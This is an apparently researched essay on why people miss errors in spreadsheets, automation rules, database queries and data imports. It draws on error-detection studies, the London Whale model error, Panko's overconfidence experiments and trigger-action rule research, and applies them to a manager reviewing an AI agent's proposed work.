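Some software scans a spreadsheet and flags suspicious-looking cells for a person to review. Aurigemma and Panko compare it to a spell checker, which catches "theb" but misses "them" where the writer meant "then". They tested two such tools, Excel's built-in error check and the commercial program Spreadsheet Professional, on the same 97 natural errors.

Five students ran both tools. They already knew where every error was and only had to judge whether the tool had flagged it in a way that would help a checker. The researchers told them to give the software the benefit of the doubt. With 97 errors and two tools, the five students had 970 chances to record a useful flag, and they recorded five, all from the same student.

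Aurigemma and Panko express this as a detection rate of 0.52%, or about one error in 200, and compare it with 56% for people. The comparison exaggerates the difference because it counts five students' judgments of the same two programs on the same errors separately. If each error is counted once, the rate is still a dismal 5% or so, since one student out of five thought the software had usefully flagged 5 of the 97 errors. The software also did worst on planning errors, as people did, so it did little to make up for their weaknesses.

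Other studies reached much more favourable conclusions. Nixon and O'Hara (2001) planted 17 errors in a version of a real company's spreadsheet and tried several tools on it. The best, the British tax authority's program, scored 84%, and another scored 80%. But Nixon planted the errors himself and judged most of the results, so he knew where to look. Neither his study nor Anderson's included many errors of business knowledge or missing logic.

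The errors in Powell and colleagues' audit of 50 working spreadsheets also occurred naturally, which makes the audit harder to dismiss. The auditors used Spreadsheet Professional to map each worksheet, coding every cell as a label, a number or a formula and showing which formulas were copies of others. Cells that break the pattern, such as a typed number in a column of formulas, stand out on these maps. Of the errors they found, the auditors identified 44% from the maps, 34% from the program's automated tests, 3% with a second program and 18% by reading the remaining formulas.

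These percentages are shares of the errors that the auditors found, not of all the errors in the workbooks. If the auditors missed most of the planning errors, as Aurigemma and Panko suspect, the software's share would look high even though it had missed those errors too. The order of work also favoured the software, because reading came last and got no credit for errors it would have caught if they had not already been found.

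The audit defined errors broadly and counted hard-coded numbers, which software can easily detect. These made up 182 of the 483 separate errors, but leaving them out lowers the share of errors found with the help of software only from 81% to 79%.

A more convincing explanation is that the two studies used the software differently and on different material. Aurigemma and Panko tested only the flags, while the audit's most productive tool was the map, which a person has to interpret. Large working spreadsheets also contain many copied formulas, so they have many patterns that an error can break. Some of their faults are visible without knowing the business, such as references to blank cells. Of the blank-cell references that Spreadsheet Professional flagged, 90% were genuine reference errors. The students' forecasts mostly contained wrong ideas about how to calculate income, which can leave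 no visible irregularity in a spreadsheet.

Even in the audit, a single automated flag was poor evidence of an error. The program raised 62,719 flags, 90% of them on cells without an error, and it missed 64% of the error cells. Newer tools may do better than these old ones, but any software without information about a spreadsheet's purpose would still find broken patterns rather than wrong ideas. In the sales workbook, such a tool might well flag the commission formula for omitting the last rows of a column, but it would have no basis for flagging a deletion that follows its stated criterion exactly.

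### Whether experience helps

Researchers disagree about whether experienced users find more errors. In Galletta's 1993 experiment, people with more spreadsheet experience worked faster but did not find more errors. Panko accepts this result and adds that other studies, many using the same spreadsheet-checking task, found roughly the same detection rates regardless of who did the checking.

Bishop and McDaid concluded the opposite, after their professionals corrected 79% of formula errors and their students 63%. They suggest that Galletta's team found no difference because it relied on people's own descriptions of their expertise, whereas Bishop and McDaid knew in advance that their professionals used spreadsheets at work.

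That is a reasonable criticism, but Bishop and McDaid's own comparison has weaknesses. It included only 13 professionals, who had agreed individually to take part and worked without a time limit, while the students did the exercise in a 60-minute class. The comparison also doesn't show which kind of experience made the difference. Eight of the 13 professionals were accountants, and Galletta's participants with accounting expertise found more errors than the others. Bishop and McDaid reply that the workbook needed little specialist knowledge and that their students were studying accounting too. But the students were only in their second year, so knowledge of accounting could still explain at least part of the gap.

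The two studies agree that experienced people are quicker. They probably also find somewhat more errors, particularly when they know the business behind the numbers. Still, Bishop and McDaid's professionals failed to correct more than a quarter of the errors, and Anderson's participants missed almost two-thirds despite years of practice. Howe and Simkin looked for personal characteristics that would predict who finds errors, but the only general conclusion Powell and colleagues could draw from this analysis was that formula errors are harder to find than other types.

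### The London Whale

Participants in an experiment have little to lose if they miss an error. JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on the "London Whale" trades, made by its Chief Investment Office. One of the controls on those trades was a spreadsheet model that the bank's own reviewers had approved.

The model calculated value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose in a day under ordinary market conditions. The U.S. Senate's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes what happened, drawing partly on the bank's internal task force report. In January 2012 the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million. Instead of cutting the positions, the office pressed for approval of a new model that it expected to produce a much lower VaR. A senior manager on the trading side told the model's developer to "keep the pressure on our friends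 in Model Validation".

The bank's Model Review Group noted that the calculation ran on spreadsheets with manual steps and was therefore "error prone". Staff had to copy and paste data from one spreadsheet to another, according to the task force report quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. The group still approved the model on 30 January, on the understanding that the office would automate the process. The office never automated it, and nobody followed up.

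After the losses, the bank looked at the model again and found an error in a formula. The Baseline Scenario's *The Importance of Excel* (2013) quotes the task force's account. The spreadsheet was supposed to subtract an old rate from a new one and divide the difference by the average of the two. It divided by their sum instead. Since the average of two numbers is half their sum, the answer was always half what it should have been:

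(new − old) / (new + old) = ½ × (new − old) / [(new + old) / 2]

If a rate rose from 4% to 5%, for example, the intended result was 1/4.5, or about 22%, but the spreadsheet gave 1/9, or about 11%, which looks no less plausible. The task force concluded that the error probably halved the calculated volatility (the measured size of market movements) and so lowered the VaR. It was an execution error because the developer had meant to use the average.

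The reviewers may not have seen this formula. The task force found that staff often changed formulas while the model was in use, and that the model included a component the Model Review Group had never tested or approved. The case is therefore better evidence about approving a process than about reading a formula. The reviewers recognised that the process was likely to produce errors, accepted a promise to fix it later, and could not see what changed afterwards.

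The formula alone did not cause the losses. The Senate report blames a much wider failure of risk management, including the bank's decision to keep the old VaR limit when the new model took effect. But a lower VaR let the traders buy more. The nominal value of the portfolio roughly tripled, from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told Congress that the new model had allowed the traders to take more risk and contributed to the outcome.

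Comparing the two models' results could have alerted the bank to a problem without anyone reading a formula. On the day the new model took effect, it put the office's VaR at $66 million, while the old one gave $132 million. The office had forecast that the change of method would lower the figure by 44%, so a large drop seemed to confirm that the new model was working. The bank would normally have run both models side by side for several months and examined any differences. It didn't this time, and the U.S. Senate investigators found no evidence that the reviewers asked why the number had fallen so far. The developer, who was entering data by hand each trading day, didn't notice the faulty results until April or May.

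## Why people trust spreadsheets that are wrong

Experiments suggest that the JPMorgan developer's failure to notice the faulty results was fairly ordinary. People who have just built a spreadsheet tend to considerably overestimate the chance that it is correct.

Brown and Gould found signs of overconfidence in 1987, when they asked nine experienced developers to rate their confidence in the spreadsheets they had built. The average answer was "quite confident", although every developer had made at least one error. Panko (2003), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, points out that "quite confident" was only the fourth of five points on the scale, so it may have meant moderate confidence, and that nobody can compare a rating of four with an error rate. So he asked people for a probability instead.

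### Two experiments on confidence

In the first experiment, 80 students majoring in information systems built a two-year income forecast for a company. Thirty-five worked alone and 45 worked in groups of three. Afterwards, they estimated the chance that they or their group had made an error. Those working alone put it at 18% on average, and half of them said 10% or less, but 86% of their spreadsheets (30 of 35) contained errors.

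The evidence of overconfidence is the gap between the average estimate and the actual failure rate. None of the 35 gave an estimate as high as 86%, but individual estimates weren't necessarily wrong, since someone who said 10% may have been one of the five who got the forecast right. *Exploring Human Factors in Spreadsheet Development* (Thorne and Ball, 2008) reports that overconfidence in this experiment "ranged from 80% to 100%", but those figures are the share of people whose estimates were too low and don't measure how far too low they were.

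The groups of three estimated a 13% chance of an error, and four of the 15 groups (27%) made one. This is much weaker evidence because there were so few groups. If the true chance had been 13%, four or more groups would still have made an error about one time in eight. Panko reports a highly significant difference, but his test treated the 27% as an exact figure.

Afterwards he showed one class the results, which amazed them. He then asked those who had worked alone to raise a hand if they thought they were among the few who had succeeded, and well over half did. The 2003 paper gives the share who succeeded as 18%, apparently a mix-up with the average estimate. Panko's account from 2000 gives it as 14%, which fits the 86% failure rate.

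The second experiment tested whether a warning would help. Each participant built one spreadsheet for a harder version of the income forecast and another for a bid on two walls, a task Panko had used before. Of the 55 participants with usable data, 28 first read a warning in bold type that 80% of earlier participants had made errors on the forecast and 40% on the wall bid. The other 27 read no warning. Before starting work, the unwarned group estimated their chance of making an error at 37% on average, and the warned group at 56%.

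| Task and group | Expected chance of error before the work | Expected chance after the work | Spreadsheets with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, no warning | 40% | 30% | 85% |
| Forecast, warned | 60% | 52% | 68% |
| Wall, no warning | 34% | 31% | 52% |
| Wall, warned | 53% | 34% | 46% |

The share of people who got both spreadsheets right rose from 7% without the warning to 25% with it. Panko describes this as more than a tripling, but the difference is between two people and seven. The paper's text gives the significance level as 0.40, which would mean that chance could easily explain the difference. This looks like a misprint, because the paper's table has 0.040, which fits the reported test statistic (z = 1.78). But 0.040 fits only if the test was one-sided, meaning that it checked whether the warning helped people and not whether it made them worse. A two-sided test would give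 about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The improvement was not significant on either task alone.

The warning probably helped somewhat, but the result needs replication. Panko has become less enthusiastic about it. *Two Experiments in Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, the later published version, reports that the warning reduced errors "somewhat", and by 2014 he was calling the reduction minimal.

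The warning affected confidence more than Panko's paper suggests. Before they started, the warned participants estimated their risk of error at 56%, averaged across the two spreadsheets. Their average failure rate per spreadsheet was 57%, compared with about 69% for the unwarned group. Their average estimate was therefore almost exactly right, although they underestimated the risk on the forecast and overestimated it on the wall. Panko concludes that even the warned group was overconfident because 75% of its members got at least one spreadsheet wrong, but they had estimated the risk for each spreadsheet separately, not the risk of failing at least one.

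The warned group had been told a specific failure rate for the exact task they were doing, but they discounted a good part of it within one session. Their average estimate of the chance of an error fell from 56% before the work to 43% after it, and on the wall task it ended up almost the same as the unwarned group's. Across everyone in the experiment, the average estimate fell from 49% to 38%.

### Why confidence stays high

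Spreadsheet errors usually go unnoticed, so an author who skips checking finishes sooner and rarely sees any bad consequences. She learns from experience that checking is unnecessary. Panko supports this explanation with research on experts in other fields. Expert bridge players, who see how each hand turns out and analyse it, judge their chances well. Blackjack dealers have as much practice but no reason to think about a hand after it ends, and they judge the odds no better than anyone else.

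Missing feedback is a plausible cause of overconfidence, but if it were the main problem, supplying feedback should help a good deal. In *Are We Overconfident in Our Understanding of Overconfidence?* (2014), Panko reports that Justin Goo tried this with spreadsheets for a 2002 doctoral dissertation. Feedback reduced overconfidence somewhat, but there was no statistically significant reduction in errors.

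*Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2023) examines managers who competed repeatedly in a tournament with high rewards and learned each time how they had done relative to the others. They still made overconfident predictions about how they would place. They also remembered their past results as better than they had been, and those who inflated their results more tended to be more overconfident. The study suggests that people can receive regular feedback and still not learn much from it, although predicting one's place in a tournament is different from judging a spreadsheet.

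Panko's second explanation is that catching some errors makes people feel they have caught them all. He compares spreadsheet developers to ships' officers in a simulator, who repeatedly steered too close to other vessels and became more confident each time they avoided a collision. Panko's 2016 paper reports an unpublished study in which developers said they didn't see how their spreadsheets could contain an error, because they had spent "so much time" testing them.

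He takes the rise in confidence during the warning experiment as support for this idea. The support is weak because he didn't report whether people who corrected more errors gained more confidence. People may instead feel surer of a job once it is finished and the numbers look reasonable. Some increase would be justified, since correcting a few mistakes does improve a spreadsheet. But the increase was too large, whatever its cause, because the estimates were moving away from the true failure rate.

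The evidence is better for a third explanation, that people don't add up small risks. Panko asked the participants in the warning experiment how likely they were to make an error in a single cell. They said 12.5% on average, with almost no difference between the warned and unwarned groups. The model solution for the forecast had 42 cells and the one for the wall had 25. If each cell has a 12.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

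1 − (1 − 0.125)⁴² = 99.6% for the forecast, and

1 − (1 − 0.125)²⁵ = 96.5% for the wall.

The same people had estimated a 30% to 60% chance of an error in a whole spreadsheet. Panko calls their guess of 12.5% for one cell "shockingly low", but it was more than twice the cell error rates he had measured on similar tasks. They overestimated the risk for one cell and underestimated it for the whole spreadsheet, as one would expect if they had never connected the two. *Thinking is Bad* describes the same mistake: given an error rate of 5% per formula, many people suppose that the whole spreadsheet has only a 15% or 20% chance of containing an error. With just ten formulas, the chance is already 40%. The paper doesn't cite an experiment showing that people make this mistake.

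Poor arithmetic can't fully explain people's confidence either. The warning included the failure rate for a complete spreadsheet, so they didn't have to calculate it, yet their confidence gradually rose again as they worked.

Overconfidence also tends to grow as a task gets harder, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. For example, the unwarned group in the second experiment failed more often on the forecast than on the wall (85% against 52%), yet after the work they gave almost identical estimates for the two (30% and 31%). In the first experiment, people working alone failed about three times as often as groups, but their estimates were only slightly more cautious.

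This pattern is well supported, and it would follow if people guess about 30% whatever the task, because the gap between guess and reality would then be widest on the hardest tasks. But it doesn't explain why people don't notice the difficulty. In an earlier experiment with the wall task, Panko (1996, *Hitting the Wall*) asked 72 students to rate its difficulty on a five-point scale. Those who got it wrong rated it 2.13 on average, and those who got it right rated it 2.25. Their confidence ratings for the result did not distinguish the two groups either.

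The last explanation is the spreadsheet's appearance. Reithel, Nichols and Robinson (1996) showed people four spreadsheets: short and plain, short and well formatted, long and plain, and long and well formatted. According to Panko, people had modest confidence in the first three and much more in the last. Length should have lowered their confidence, because a longer spreadsheet has more places for an error.

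Panko suggests that people were answering an easier question than the one they had been asked. He gives the example of a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately say that the ball costs ten cents, because subtracting a dollar from $1.10 is easy, but the right answer is five cents. Someone who can't readily tell whether a large workbook is correct may likewise judge whether it looks professional. His 2003 paper instead suggests a form of denial, in which people persuade themselves that a long spreadsheet doesn't need checking because checking it is so unpleasant. The experiment's results fit both explanations. Trusting a long, well-formatted workbook may also be reasonable, because an author who formats it carefully may well have been careful with the formulas too.

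### Limits and later challenges

Panko's participants in both experiments were undergraduates. All had taken a course that taught spreadsheets and another that used them heavily, but none had built many at work. He argues that their inexperience matters little, because undergraduates and experienced MBA students had made errors at about the same rate on the wall task. But people who make errors at the same rate are not necessarily equally overconfident. Brown and Gould studied experienced professionals, but only nine of them, and the rating scale was vague.

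Evidence from other working people is scarce. Discover's *Spreadsheet risks in science* describes a small survey of researchers by AlTarawneh and Thorne, in which 71% had taught themselves to use spreadsheets and only 20% had colleagues check their work. AlTarawneh and Thorne suspect overconfidence. They may be right, but their figures describe habits, and people may skip a check because they are short of time.

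The work also comes largely from the University of Hawaii, where Panko taught. Goo's dissertation came from there, as did a later one that complicates Panko's account. *Self-efficacy, confidence, and overconfidence as contributing factors to spreadsheet development errors* (Takaki, 2005) looked at confidence together with self-efficacy, a person's belief in their ability to do a certain kind of task. Among highly confident people, those with high self-efficacy made fewer errors than those with low self-efficacy. High confidence may therefore be a worse sign in people who doubt their general skill with spreadsheets.

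The main independent study, from Cardiff, is Thorne, Ball and Lawson's *A Novel Approach to Formulae Production and Overconfidence Measurement to Reduce Risk* (2008). They asked 57 students to write formulas for five increasingly complicated grading problems. On average 80% of the answers were wrong, and the students were overconfident about them. When the same students gave examples of correct marks and grades instead of formulas, 98% of the answers were right and their confidence roughly matched their accuracy.

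This agrees only loosely with Panko's findings. Thorne and colleagues invented their own measure, which averaged each student's confidence with how easy the student had found the task, so it can't give a figure comparable to 18% against 86%. All the students also did the examples second, after they had already thought about the same problems. And they apparently wrote their formulas on paper, where Excel couldn't reject a missing bracket, which may help explain why so many were wrong.

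Moore and Healy argue in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* that researchers have used the word "overconfidence" for three different things and created apparent contradictions by treating them as one. Two of these are overestimating one's own performance and overestimating one's rank among other people. In both of Panko's experiments, people overestimated their own performance. In the first, those working alone also thought they had done better than others, estimating an 18% chance of an error for themselves and 22% for others. In the second, people thought others had done better than they had. Panko found this surprising, but people can overestimate their performance without overestimating their rank.

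Measured confidence also depends on how researchers ask about it. *How do risk attitudes affect measured confidence?* (Murad, Sefton and Starmer, 2014) compared ordinary self-reports with a method in which people put a price on a bet that depended on their own performance. The self-reports reproduced the hard-easy effect, but the bets made people look generally underconfident, partly because people who dislike risk put a low price on any bet. Allowing for that reduced the underconfidence but did not eliminate it, according to CeDEx, the Nottingham research centre where the work was done. Panko's participants gave self-reports with no reward for accuracy, so his figures may exaggerate how sure they were. A better measure seems unlikely to close the gap between 18% and 86%, but it could close the one for groups of three.

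Panko himself makes the most basic challenge, in a 2014 paper that questions whether overconfidence explains why organisations ignore spreadsheet errors. He proposes "risk blindness" instead, meaning that people mainly fail to perceive the risk, rather than underrate it. He cites a study in which drivers who knew a road took its blind bends too fast to be able to avoid an accident, while drivers new to it slowed down. If he is right, telling people their error rate will do less good than hoped, because it won't help them notice the error in front of them. The modest results of the warning experiment are consistent with this but don't prove it.

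### From authors to approvers

Nearly all of these people were judging their own work, whereas the sales manager is judging an agent's. This should help her in one respect, because she didn't write the commission formula and has no pride in it to protect. In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko gave students their own wall spreadsheets back, taught them for 20 minutes how to look for errors, and didn't tell them whether there were any. Of the 19 students whose spreadsheets were wrong, only three corrected them, and 12 changed nothing. People checking somebody else's spreadsheet typically find half or more of the errors. The comparison isn't clean, because the students' spreadsheets were also harder to read than the tidy ones in other experiments. But Panko suggests that the frame of mind that led someone to make an error may also stop them from seeing it.

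An office worker who approves a formula written by an AI agent can still be overconfident about it. The closest evidence comes from *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), in which sixty students checked a spreadsheet that they had not written and that contained eight planted errors. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors and were overconfident about how well they had done, which pride of authorship can't explain. However, the students were confident in their own checking, and an approver's confidence may depend at least as much on her opinion of the agent, which these studies didn't measure.

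The effect of appearance is the most likely to carry over to AI agents' work, because the people in Reithel's experiment were also judging spreadsheets made by others. It may even be a greater problem with agents. Neat formatting in a long workbook is at least some evidence that a person took care. An agent can add headings, colours and consistent number formats in seconds, whether or not the formulas are right, so a neat layout gives the manager very little evidence that they are.

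Missing feedback should also affect how people approve AI proposals. If an office worker approves a proposed commission formula and nobody complains about the payments, she will probably count it as a success, and the next approval will feel a little safer. Small risks also add up over a series of approvals, as they do over a column of formulas. If each of 20 proposals had a 2% chance of being wrong, there would be about a 33% chance that at least one was, but she sees them one at a time, and each looks safe.

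It is harder to say whether catching an error would make an approver too confident. An author who fixes her own mistake can credit her own skill. An approver who finds a mistake can do the same, but she has also learned that the agent makes them. If the manager notices that the commission formula stops at row 480, she ought to check the reminder rule and the duplicate deletion more carefully, but she may instead feel that she has checked enough for the day.

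## Errors in automation rules, database queries and data clean-up

If the sales manager approves a wrong commission formula, she gets a wrong number, which she can correct when she notices it. The reminder rule and the duplicate deletion can do more harm, because the rule keeps e-mailing customers long after she has approved it and the deletion removes the rows she would need to find the mistake. Database queries, which select and summarise records, usually don't change any data, but the person who asked often sees the answer without the records behind it.

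There is much less evidence on automation rules, database queries and data clean-up than on spreadsheets. Most studies of automation rules are about lights, doors and blinds in smart homes, and several have only about 30 participants, often students. They show how people misread rules, but their percentages may not apply to an office, where the person approving a rule knows the customers and has more to lose from a mistake.

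### How an automation rule runs

Many trigger-action rules don't make clear when they should start. Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*, traced much of this confusion to the difference between events, which happen at an instant, such as a payment arriving, and states, which last for a while, such as a balance being unpaid. In their two user studies, people interpreted rules inconsistently and made errors when creating rules for a particular behaviour.

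The reminder rule e-mails every customer with an unpaid balance, but its description does not specify whether it does so once, daily or every time the balance changes. Suppose that on the afternoon of 1 March a customer receives a $1,000 invoice due on 31 March. She pays $400 on 15 March and the rest on the afternoon of 10 April.

| When the rule runs | E-mails under the rule as proposed | E-mails if the manager adds "only if the due date has passed" |
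|---|---|---|
| When the balance first rises above zero | 1, on 1 March | None |
| Whenever the balance changes and is still above zero | 2, on 1 and 15 March | None |
| Every morning while the balance is above zero | 40, from 2 March to 10 April | 10, from 1 to 10 April |

If the rule starts when a balance changes, adding the missing due date stops the premature reminders, but this customer then never gets one, even when she is late. A sensible weekly reminder needs a schedule, a due date and a record of when the last e-mail went out.

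Participants in a study by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, made repairs of this kind. They added "WHILE the clock is 10pm" to a rule that started with some other event, expecting the rule to run at 10 pm as well. The rule then almost never ran, because the other event had to happen at exactly 10 pm.

Rules also go wrong when nobody reverses their effects. Huang and Cakmak distinguish instantaneous actions, such as sending an e-mail, from extended actions, which finish by themselves, and sustained actions, which last until something ends them. Putting a late payer's account on hold is a sustained action, so a rule that does this needs a second rule to lift the hold after the customer pays.

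Two rules can also trigger each other. If the reminder rule runs whenever the balance changes, and another rule adds a $10 late fee whenever a reminder goes out, the fee changes the balance, which triggers another reminder. Each rule looks reasonable on its own, but together they could keep adding fees until someone stops them.

Some of these errors are easier for software to catch than others. In *Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces*, Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner (2019) checked eight commercial platforms against nine types of error. The platforms included Microsoft Flow and Zapier, which offices also use. All eight allowed conflicting rules and actions that nobody reverses. Only two platforms actively blocked any of the errors, and they blocked only triggers that combined two events or two states.

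Palekar and colleagues classed missing triggers and missing actions as errors that software can't detect or prevent from the rule alone, because doing so requires information about what the user intended. The missing due date is an error of this type. Their table marks missing triggers as not applicable to Flow and Zapier, which didn't let users combine several triggers. But both platforms let users put conditions on a trigger, so a user could still forget a condition.

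Omissions may be common in rules that people write themselves. Nandi and Ernst (2016) analysed 96 rules that users had written for openHAB, an open-source home automation platform, and found that 80% had fewer triggers than they needed. This is the closest figure to an error rate for rules in use, but a program inferred the necessary triggers from each rule's actions, so some of the users may have wanted exactly what they wrote.

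### How well people predict what a rule will do

Someone approving an automation rule has to predict what it will do. In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues (2019) tested how well 153 online participants could predict the behaviour of rules the researchers had written. Half of the rules contained a bug from one of ten classes, which covered control flow, timing and mistaken expectations. For most classes, participants found it harder to predict a rule's behaviour correctly when it contained the bug.

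This is a bad pattern for an approver, who most needs a correct prediction when the rule is faulty. A smaller experiment indicates how large the effect can be. In *Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development* (2022), Zancanaro, Gallitto and colleagues gave 30 psychology students without programming experience six smart-home scenarios. Each scenario described what the householder wanted and gave one or two rules meant to achieve it. The students chose from four answers about what would happen.

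Four of the scenarios had working rules and two had faulty ones. In one faulty scenario, two rules triggered each other endlessly, and in the other, a rule kept running because the state that had triggered it was still true. Brackenbury and colleagues' example of the second bug is a rule that orders a pizza when its owner comes within a mile of a pizza shop and keeps ordering while she is there. The daily version of the reminder rule has the same bug but repeats more slowly.

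Each student saw half of the rules with the word IF, and half with WHEN for events and WHILE for states. The paper reports the scores for all scenarios and the number of students who got the faulty ones right, from which one can work out the rest:

| Wording | Correct on working rules | Correct on faulty rules | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF | 82% | 30% | 64% |
| WHEN and WHILE | 90% | 57% | 79% |

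On faulty rules, the students scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing when they saw the usual IF wording. The clearer wording helped considerably, but they still got more than four in ten wrong. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 with either wording, so it barely reflected the difference in accuracy.

The gap between working and faulty rules may be partly specific to this experiment, because there were only two faulty scenarios and both depended on the system checking its rules repeatedly. An explanation of this cycle seemed to help with the faulty IF scenario, which seven of the 15 students who had read the explanation got right, compared with two of the 15 who hadn't. That difference is only just statistically significant, and the explanation made no significant difference to overall scores. The effect of wording is better supported, and Andrao, Balducci and colleagues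 (2023), in *Understanding Concepts, Methods and Tools for End-User Control of Automations*, cite other studies that found it. Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2025), in *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, still describe non-programmers as often mixing up events and states.

### Choosing between rules that software proposes

The task in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues was closer to approving an agent's work. Thirty people tried to fix faulty rules in a simulated smart home, with five tasks each. Ten of them edited the rules by hand. The other 20 used one of two tools that generated possible fixes from a record of what had gone wrong, so they mainly had to review the suggestions and pick one.

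Reviewing rules was easier than writing them. Of the ten people working by hand, at most two completely fixed any one of the four harder tasks, and five fixed the simplest one. They misunderstood the logic inside a rule in 21 of their 50 sessions, and all 21 ended in failure. People using the tools misunderstood the logic about as often, in 43 of 100 sessions, but 26 of those sessions still ended with a complete fix. An approver can apparently choose a correct rule without fully understanding it, if the software offers one.

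Participants were not very good at telling correct fixes from incorrect ones. In one task, both tools produced a correct fix, but only 50% to 60% of participants chose it. In 10 of the 100 sessions with the tools, participants rejected every correct fix. One woman turned down a fix that would have stopped a blind from opening at the wrong time, because she thought the added condition would make the blind open more often.

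Reviewers also misread the rules far more often than people working by hand. The researchers saw misreadings in one session of manual work, compared with 28 and 18 instances with the two tools. People mistook "above" for "below", or the brightness in the office for the brightness outside. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people read rules less accurately when they didn't write them. That is plausible, but the reviewers also had several suggested fixes to read, so they had more chances to misread something. Either explanation would be a reason for the sales manager to read the small words in a rule carefully.

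Showing people what a rule would do, instead of its text, may help. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Trigger-Action Programs Through Novel Visualizations of Program Differences*, asked 107 people online to choose between similar sets of rules. For example, one set relocks the front door if it unlocks while Alice is asleep *and* it is night, while another relocks it if she is asleep *or* it is night. The texts look much alike, but under the first set the door can stay unlocked while Alice naps in the afternoon.

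Some participants saw only the rules, and some saw them side by side with the differences highlighted, as in a document with tracked changes. Others saw the situations in which the rules would lead to different results, or general statements such as "the front door will always be locked". On average, people got 2.9 of the six tasks right. Reading the rules was good enough for short, simple sets. For most of the long sets, people did significantly better with at least one of the displays of results or general statements, and took no longer.

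However, their confidence did not differ significantly between the displays, so people who were struggling with the text didn't seem to know it. People also may not look at results unless the software shows them automatically. Zhang and colleagues' tools could show what each suggested fix would have done in the past, but participants consulted this in only 9 of 100 sessions.

### How a reasonable request becomes a wrong query

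An agent that answers a question from a database typically writes a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The query picks out records (a filter), matches records in one table with those in another (a join) and combines them into totals or averages (a grouping). Each step can go wrong without an error message. Suppose the sales manager moves her data into a database and asks how much customers still owe.

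The agent might filter for sales whose status is not "paid":

`SELECT SUM(amount) FROM sales WHERE status <> 'paid'`

A query that totals sales whose status is not "paid" looks right, but SQL leaves out any sale with no status, because it treats a comparison with a missing value as unknown rather than true. If 60 sales of $1,000 each have the status "unpaid" and another 20 have no status, the query returns $60,000 instead of $80,000.

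A join can count sales twice or leave them out. If the agent matches sales with payments, a $1,000 sale that a customer paid in two instalments appears on two lines, and adding up the sale amounts gives $2,000. The most common kind of join drops sales that have no matching payment, so a list of debts made this way would omit customers who have paid nothing.

Grouping data is risky when a question can reasonably be interpreted in more than one way. If the northern region made 10 sales averaging $1,000 and the southern region made 90 averaging $2,000, the average sale is $1,900, but the average of the two regional averages is $1,500. Someone who asks for "the average across regions" might mean either, and both numbers look plausible.

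Ning, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, studied the errors in database queries that four AI systems wrote from plain-English questions. The best system, which used GPT-4, got 86.7% of the queries right on a test that left out the hardest questions. Newer models do better, so that rate is a poor guide to a current agent's accuracy. The four systems also tended to fail on the same questions despite their different designs, and this finding may be more lasting. If that is still true, asking a second AI model to check a query would catch fewer errors than one might hope.

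The researchers also compared the words in each question that most influenced the system with the words that two SQL experts had marked as important. The overlap between these sets differed significantly between correct and wrong queries, and the researchers link errors to a mismatch between the sets. This correlation doesn't show that the mismatch caused the errors, but it suggests a simple check of going through the request word by word to see where each important word appears in the query.

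Ning and colleagues tested whether three aids helped 26 participants find and repair errors in database queries. One aid explained the query step by step, one drew it as a diagram, and one discussed it with the user in a chat. All three had seemed useful in earlier evaluations, although most such evaluations had used simple errors. The aids had only a limited effect on how accurately or quickly participants found and repaired the more complicated errors in this study.

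With 26 participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but there is also good reason to expect explanations to be of limited help. A faithful explanation of the first query above would describe it as adding up all sales whose status is not "paid", which is what the manager thought she had asked for. To see the problem, she would have to know about the missing values or look at the records.

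### Scripts and macros

There is even less evidence on scripts and macros. Ko and colleagues' definition of a program covers recorded macros as well as formulas. A macro recorded while the user selects rows 2 to 480 will normally select the same rows next month, even if the number of sales has changed, so it has the same weakness as the commission formula. Its changes are also harder to reverse, because Excel's Undo command generally doesn't work on them.

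Kuttal, Sarma and colleagues watched 16 end-user programmers debug mashups, small programs that combine data from several websites. The participants spent much of their time looking for bugs and information about them. The study was qualitative and gives little indication of how many errors people would find in an office script, let alone one written by an agent. The spreadsheet studies are probably the best guide for now, although a script shows its user even less of what it is doing than a spreadsheet's grid of results does.

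### Data that changes or disappears without warning

Software can also damage data while working as designed. The best-documented case involves gene names. Excel tries to recognise dates as people enter or import data, so it turns SEPT2 into 2-Sep and MARCH1 into 1-Mar. It also reads some laboratory identifiers as numbers in scientific notation, according to *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016). For example, 2310009E13 becomes 2.31E+19 (the paper misprints the exponent as 13).

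Researchers first described gene name errors in Excel files in 2004. Ziemann and colleagues later found them in about a fifth of papers with gene lists in supplementary Excel files, a figure that *Gene Updater* (2022) still repeats. For *Gene name errors* (2021), Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues scanned files published from 2014 to 2020 to see whether the publicity had reduced the errors. They found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 articles with Excel gene lists (30.9%) and no sign of a decline after 2016.

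The rise from a fifth to almost a third doesn't necessarily mean that scientists became more careless. The newer scan also caught gene names that had turned into five-digit numbers, which is how Excel stores dates internally (2 September 2016 is 42615). The figures also don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors authors corrected before publication or whether reviewers opened the files. They do show that such errors can survive publication for years, even after a widely known warning. The committee that names human genes eventually changed some of the names, including SEPT1, which is now SEPTIN1.

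Excel can turn a part number such as 3-4 into a date, and an office worker can't easily rename her customers' part numbers to prevent this. Excel can also drop the leading zeros from an account code or replace the last digit of a 16-digit card number with a zero. An agent that imports a file may cause the same damage and still accurately report that it imported all 511 rows.

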